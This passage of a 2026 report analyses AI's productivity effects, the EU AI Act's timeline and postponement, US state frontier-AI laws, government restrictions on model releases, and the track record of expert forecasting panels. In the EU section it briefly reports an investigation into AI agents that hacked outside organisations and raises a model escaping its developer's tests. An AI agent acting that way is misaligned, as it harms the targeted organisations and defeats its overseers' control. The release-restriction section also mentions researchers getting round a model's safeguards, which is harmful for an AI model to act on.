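| Output, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Hours worked, annual rate | 0% |
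| Output per hour, compared with a year earlier | 2.4% |

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month and that the economy lost jobs in November. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing workers, but it could have other causes. The quarterly figures are also very noisy and subject to revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised this to 4.9% after new data increased the estimate of GDP growth from 3.4%. Growth over the year is steadier, but the Bureau revised that too, from the 2.1% reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is as large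 as the whole annual gain from AI in the economists' overall forecast.

Productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle. When firms are unsure about the future, they often meet higher demand with the staff they have, so output rises while hours stay the same. Productivity last grew faster than 4.9% in the third quarter of 2020, during the pandemic and two years before ChatGPT was released.

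Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This increase is hard to attribute to AI, because the recent period includes three years before ChatGPT and the earlier one includes a financial crisis. The recent rate is also close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

The investment boom makes GDP harder to interpret, because a new data centre adds to GDP while companies are building it, whether or not it later helps anyone work faster. AI-related investment rose by 1.1% of GDP between 2022 and the end of 2025, about 0.4 points a year. But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP excludes imports. Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year* reports that Goldman concluded AI added almost nothing to US growth in 2025.

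Researchers can learn more by comparing firms, industries or groups of workers than from economy-wide data. In March, Goldman found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). These findings are compatible because a 30% productivity gain in 3% of working hours would raise total output by less than 1%, spread over several years.

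The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young people. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since generative AI became widespread. More recent payroll data covering 4.6 million workers show this group's employment shrinking by more than 4% a year. But a Danish study cited by Karger and colleagues found similar declines that had little to do with whether employers used AI. Firms may have cut junior hiring for other reasons, such as weaker demand.

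Goldman expects the earliest gains in information, professional services, insurance and finance. If AI follows the path of computers, Peng's schedule implies that productivity in these industries should start to grow faster than in other industries around 2030, several years before the effect shows up in national figures. If this happens by 2028, AI will be spreading faster than computers did.

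## The EU AI Act

A firm can reorganise around AI as soon as its managers agree. Governments usually take longer because many people have to agree on a law and others then have to enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is useful for measuring this delay because each step has an official date. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text.

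The Act's duties depend mainly on what people use an AI system for. It bans a few uses. It allows "high-risk" uses but attaches duties to them, such as managing risks, keeping records and having a person oversee the system. According to the law firm Freshfields, high-risk uses include hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

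### From proposal to duty

Most of the dates in this table come from another law firm, CMS. The last column gives the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks around each date.

| Date | Step | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | A few seconds (GPT-3) |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on a text | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Between 3.5 minutes and 1 hour |
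| 2 February 2025 | The first bans begin | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 3 h 34 min (GPT-5) |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk duties | Probably over 16 hours |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 140 to 440 hours, if the trend continues |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside products | 300 to 2,000 hours, if the trend continues |

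The last two rows start from 40 hours in November 2026 and use doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months. The highest figure, 2,000 hours, is about a year of one person's work.

Stand-alone high-risk systems originally had to comply by August 2026, more than five years after the Act was proposed. The deadline is now more than six and a half years after the proposal. Products such as medical devices, which already need approval under other rules, have until August 2028.

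These time horizons matter less for some parts of the Act than for others. Hiring software can reject people unfairly however capable AI becomes, so a rule about hiring goes out of date slowly. Rules about the most capable models go out of date much faster. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the 2021 proposal covered only systems with a specific purpose, and that lawmakers added a section on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first duties for those models began 32 months after that release, and the Commission could not enforce them until 44 months after it.

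Lawmakers had defined a "serious incident" with finished systems in mind, and they did not adapt the definition when they later added models to the Act. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a company's own tests.

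### Why the high-risk duties came late

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards, technical specifications that companies can follow to show they comply. Those standards were not going to be ready by August 2026. In its memorandum for the amendment, the European Commission also blamed late guidance and countries that had been slow to appoint national authorities. The Commission itself missed a February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

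Companies and other governments also pushed for weaker or later rules. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation. That July, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission presented the amendment as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive (European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026)). It is hard to tell how much the pressure mattered, because the missing standards would have caused problems anyway.

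Negotiation took up much of the original timetable, and the Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed. The amendment took only eight months from proposal to entry into force. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after a nine-hour session, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date it took effect, six days before the old deadline. That deadline probably sped up the negotiations, because without a deal the duties would have taken effect without the standards.

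AI changed a good deal even in those eight months. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of realistic freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% by mid-2026.

### The case for and against postponement

The main argument for postponement is cost. A company that built its own testing procedure in 2026 might have had to replace it when the official standard appeared. In countries without an authority, companies would also have had nobody to ask what the law required.

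GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that 11% of model releases came late to the EU or never arrived. Supporters can also cite this as evidence that regulation sometimes keeps new models out of Europe. But the figure for the UK, which has no comparable law, was 7%, so the Act, whose high-risk duties had not yet begun, cannot explain most of the delays.

The case against postponement is that companies could already do much of what the Act requires. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, argued on its blog that companies could assess their own risk management, documentation and human oversight without waiting for standards. (The same post wrongly predicted that the August 2026 deadline would hold, calling it "real, confirmed, and not moving".) Postponement also delays safeguards for the people the Act is meant to protect. A job applicant whom software rejects unfairly, for example,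 will wait another 16 months for them, and companies that prepared on time get nothing for it.

The missing standards justified delaying the duties that depend on them, such as those on accuracy, but were a weaker reason for delaying the other duties.

The Commission wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament's committees rejected this as too uncertain, and the final law has fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, but the standards could be late again.

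### Laws that took a year or two

"Nudification" apps create fake nude or sexual images of real people. Early in 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made thousands of these images, some showing children. Negotiators added a ban on such apps to the amendment they were already discussing. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)), less than a year after the scandal. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

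The ban came quickly because a suitable bill was already moving through Parliament, the harm was easy to define and companies didn't need a technical standard to comply. Enforcement is still uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

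Three American states have also passed laws on the most advanced models faster than the EU did:

| Law | Bill introduced | First duties | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months |
| EU ban on nudification | November 2025 | December 2026 | 12 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
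| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2025 or later | January 2027 | At most 24 months |

The Illinois figure is an upper limit because the legislature's current two-year term began in January 2025. California's figure is too low because it doesn't count the time spent on a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Counting from that bill, California took 23 months.

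The state laws require less than the AI Act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York and California require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois adds yearly independent audits, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A handful of companies can publish documents without waiting for a standards body, and each state has to satisfy one legislature rather than 27 national governments.

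The federal government tried to discourage such laws with a December 2025 executive order against state rules that conflict with the president's lighter approach (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois followed in July.

### When will a government restrict a release?

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the LEAP panel forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If these dates mean the end of each year, the forecast implies a chance of about 11% a year through 2028 and 16% to 18% a year after that.

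Forecasters who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model in April because it was so good at finding security flaws. They thought the EU might act first, once the Commission gained new powers in August. Those who expected a later one argued that companies would hold back dangerous models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

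Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains. Fable returned on 1 July. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the model was already public.

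On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. The public got the model on 9 July, after the administration had reportedly approved a broad launch. An executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could hardly refuse such a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

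If a request counts as a restriction, the event happened 16 days after the survey closed. At 11% a year, the chance of it happening that soon was about 0.5%. If only an order counts, no government is publicly known to have restricted a first release by early December, and the question is still open.

The EU has so far used milder powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In September a spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Companies have also shown some of the restraint that the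 later-date forecasters expected. On 30 September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*).

An older forecast shows how much a deadline can matter. In Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), 93 people gave a 1.9% chance that the United States would restrict foreign access to some generative AI services before 2026. It did not, which gives a 1.9% forecast an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004. But the government imposed roughly that restriction less than six months after the deadline, which would have badly surprised anyone who had read the forecast as "this won't happen".

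The Commerce Department could act within three days of Fable's release because it used powers it already had. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot see the rules, so forecasters will find it hard to predict decisions made under them. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration finished a framework for testing new models in August but had not published it by mid-October, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

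### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of danger can prompt a law that prevents the danger, which makes the forecast look wrong. Some LEAP forecasters gave lower chances of an AI catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 40% if lawmakers do nothing, and a law would remove three quarters of that risk. Suppose also that the chance of lawmakers passing it is twice the forecast they read. If a forecaster publishes the forecast f, the actual chance of an accident becomes

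0.4 × (1 − 0.75 × 2f)

If a forecaster publishes a risk of 40%, the chance of a law rises to 80% and the risk falls to 16%. Only a forecast of 25% is still correct after publication, because it gives the law a 50% chance and leaves the risk at 25%. In this example, the less accurate forecast makes people safer. Forecasters can avoid this conflict between accuracy and safety by publishing separate forecasts for the risk without a law, the risk with one, and the chance that it passes.

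Forecasts of automated AI research could have the same effect. The Center for AI Safety suggests that a government willing to block a model for its hacking skills might also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assume no slowdown from such restrictions.

A forecast can also help make itself true. Companies that expected the EU to postpone the high-risk duties had less reason to prepare for August 2026, and each unprepared company strengthened the case for postponement. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies waited for this reason. More of them may put off preparing for the new deadline of December 2027, having seen the first one move.

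## Expert panels and the difficulty of scoring delayed effects

Anyone who plans around AI forecasts needs to know whose forecasts tend to come true. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 partly to find out. LEAP and similar projects now have a short track record on AI capabilities, but hardly any on effects that take years to appear.

### How LEAP works

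Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive about $167 for each monthly survey of five or six questions and typically spend 44 minutes on it, while superforecasters receive half as much and spend twice as long.

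Experts who agree to join a panel may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Another difference was that 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that giving more weight to the underrepresented groups barely changed the results, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

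For yes-or-no questions, panel members give a probability and LEAP uses the Brier score. For quantities, they usually give three values, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the outcome will be lower. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, with a 25% chance of 9% or less and a 25% chance of more than 28%. LEAP scores each value separately. The penalty for the upper one is

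0.75 × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher

0.25 × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower

The penalty for the 28% forecast is 7.5 if the true figure turns out to be 38%, but only 2.5 if it is 18%. The weights are reversed for the lower value. As with the Brier score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. LEAP pays prizes for accuracy.

LEAP resolves questions with published data where it can. If no data exist, it will ask panel members on the resolution date to estimate the current value. It may also score some questions by comparing forecasters' answers with one another, though it did not do so in the first three surveys.

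### The spring 2026 survey

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel answered its question about general AI, meaning a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The standard is professionals' performance in 2025, so people who improve by using AI do not raise the standard. The median superforecaster and the median expert both thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

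A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the milestone differently, as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so people who quote the 2050 forecast may have different milestones in mind.

The panel also forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

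Panel members had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. About 15% of people raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. Nobody can measure these levels directly, so people may still disagree in 2040 about which one AI has reached.

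The questions about METR's time horizons will be much easier to settle. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, most of the way from 1.5 hours to the experts' forecast.

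The median expert expected AI to first complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2030, compared with 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which would take until about October 2026 at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or until February 2027 at the older rate of seven months.

The experts' two median forecasts also imply very different growth rates. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, then doubling only about every three years to reach eight hours in 2030. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but it seems more likely that many did not check one answer against the other.

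### Forecasts and outcomes

Todd, who is also on the panel, compared several forecasts with outcomes in October 2026. The table adds LEAP's own time-horizon figures.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
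| Work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Growth and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Todd's forecast for the coding benchmark was well above the average, so most of the panel missed by even more. FrontierMath scores also rose much faster than forecasters expected. Their forecasts for revenue and use were closer, and they were right that the wider economy would change little.

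According to Todd, AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only slightly. When they predicted something within six months, readers would have done well to expect it in 6 to 18 months. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, though in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of actual progress from 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. Its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

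An older tournament gives similar results for capabilities. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts in particular fields about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. This table gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

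| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

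Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

### How strong the pattern is

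The record so far suggests that forecasters underestimate AI's capabilities but are right to expect little change in growth and jobs. There are several reasons not to rely on this pattern too much.

Few questions have resolved, and their answers tend to move together, because one better model can raise the scores on every benchmark. If each figure for the tournament's four AI results is the chance forecasters gave to a result at least that good, the figures would average about 50% for well-calibrated forecasters (whose 20% forecasts, for example, come true about 20% of the time). An average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the four results were independent, but about once in ten if they all rose and fell together.

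Some groups may also be more optimistic about technology than others. In the tournament, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Todd's ranking, with company leaders closest and superforecasters and the public furthest off, may likewise reflect only that AI progress was fast. If progress had stalled in 2025, the order would probably have been reversed.

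The success on growth and jobs is not very impressive either, because a rule that nothing ever changes would also have predicted no large effect by late 2026. Most of the forecasts that could prove wrong are for later years. For example, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that LEAP expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, and the forecasts in the study by Karger and colleagues are for 2030 and 2050. Events so far have neither contradicted nor confirmed these forecasts.

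LEAP's forecasts of effects have not all been cautious. The experts' forecast for driverless cars in 2030 now looks too high, while forecasts of AI revenue were too low. Perhaps forecasters tend to underestimate both the scores and the sales of AI that people can use on a computer, and to overestimate AI that needs new machines. The climate results fit this idea, but there are too few cases to test it properly.

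Todd both answered and scored the questions, and chose which ones to discuss. In 2025 Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and the finding that almost everyone underestimated AI supports that argument. But Todd openly reports personal misses. Of five formal forecasts, three fell within Todd's ranges and two were much too slow. If the ranges were the middle 50% that LEAP asks for, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of the five to fall inside, so this result is very weak evidence about Todd's skill.

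### Every task or every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers go back further than LEAP. The research group AI Impacts carried them out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Two of the questions were about very similar milestones:

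- High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047.
- Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

The forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation were 69 years apart. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so one unusual sample does not explain it.

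Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment. But both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". Unless many respondents ignored it, the 69-year gap is not a forecast of the lag between a capability and its use.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out two other differences. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the people asked about full automation of occupations gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about the hardest job probably made full automation seem further away.

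Another change of wording had a smaller effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents when a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half how likely it was to be reached by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the median was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations and recommends reporting two dates instead of one median. The combined answers gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Reporting both dates is more honest because a single year hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their answers depend on the question.

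### Why delayed effects are harder to score

The most obvious problem is that the outcomes take so long to arrive. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts covered periods ranging from hours to years, so they don't show whether people can forecast changes that take decades. The organisations that score the forecasts may not last long enough either. LEAP's question about general AI depends on a panel vote before 2100, but the institute has only committed to running surveys for at least three years.

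When a forecast's date arrives, it may still be unclear whether AI caused the change. Experts on the panel forecast how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. If deaths fall to a million, AI might have found better drugs, or governments might have spent more on clinics. It is easy to score a forecast of deaths, but scoring a claim that AI saved a certain number of lives requires an estimate of how many people would have died without it. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, for example by persuading lawmakers to act.

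Definitions and measurements change too. When LEAP asked about AI-assisted work, it told panel members that AI had assisted about 2% of working hours in late 2024. The researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and LEAP now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. Forecasters who expected 4% by the end of 2025 were therefore predicting that the share would double. If the outcome of 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, the share grew by only about 40%, so these forecasters overestimated its growth even though they underestimated the share itself. LEAP also had to drop a question about AI in schools because panel members interpreted it in opposite ways.

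A forecast of when an effect will arrive depends on when the capability behind it is expected, and errors in the capability date and the lag can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects a capability in 2030 and its effect 12 years later, in 2042, but the capability arrives in 2026. If the effect still arrives in 2042, its forecast date is correct, but the lag was 16 years, not 12. If the lag is 12 years as predicted, the effect arrives in 2038, and the forecast date is four years off even though the forecaster got the lag right.

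People's forecasts of unemployment seem to reflect their views on capabilities in this way. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed US adults and Anthropic's staff. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could do at least four fifths of their current work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If the staff are wrong about capabilities, their unemployment forecasts will probably be wrong too, even if they are right about how capabilities affect unemployment. Karger and colleagues found that economists, by contrast, disagree mostly about how AI of any given capability will affect growth.

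### Possible remedies

Researchers can score forecasts of early indicators while they wait for the effect itself. For example, the share of working hours that AI assists should rise before AI raises output per hour. But extrapolating an indicator too far can mislead. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, noted in July that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May and was growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate, it would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028. If Todd's figure of $65 billion for September is comparable, revenue grew from May to September at a rate of less than threefold a year.

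An indicator may also stop being informative before AI reaches it. In another LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would beat a 2024 group of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many who expected this doubted it would mean much. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data. One respondent pointed out that, with new tests every two weeks, some model would eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this view, but the objections are reasonable.

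Conditional questions are another option, and LEAP has used them for effects in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from the three diseases in 2050 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Those diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. At most one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody will ever observe the difference of 1.15 million deaths between the two forecasts. The condition also has to be clear enough for people to agree in 2030 whether it was met.

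Asking experts separately for the date of a capability and the lag before its effect would help. Researchers could then score the lag forecast from the date the capability actually arrived. This would have kept the two errors in the 2042 example from cancelling out, though researchers would still have to wait for the effect.

Another approach to long-term questions is to trust forecasters with good short-term records. So far, the tournament gives little reason to favor their long-term forecasts over anyone else's. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction or other disasters by 2100. Skill may still matter, since 38 questions measure it poorly and a noisy measure can hide a real link.

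Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve, including methods that compare forecasters with one another. In reciprocal scoring, which LEAP may use, forecasters earn rewards for predicting another group's answers. If each group expects the other to try to be accurate, its best strategy is to do the same. This method provides a score within weeks, even for a question about 2100.

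This method rewards people for sharing a common mistake. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, for example, anyone who correctly expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in 2026 would have earned more by giving the median answer, about 2054.

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. In 2025, the institute asked LEAP's experts what percentage of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should answer 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, not 20%. The institute later corrected its wording, but some panel members had probably misread the question too, so the 23% is hard to interpret.

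Repeated surveys can reveal some forecasting errors before the outcomes are known. If forecasters use evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A panel that moves its dates earlier in every survey is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence. AI researchers' forecasts have moved in both directions. By 2023, researchers had later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey. But between 2022 and 2023, they moved the date for machines that can do every task from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation from 2164 to 2116.

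Surveys need to be frequent and quick to publish for this to be useful. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon". LEAP's monthly surveys are much faster, and it plans to repeat its main questions every year. LEAP also has to keep its members, because if the more sceptical ones leave, the median will move even if nobody changes their mind. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second, but by only 4% between the second and third. LEAP avoided part of this problem for the Technological Richter Scale by comparing only the people who answered both times.
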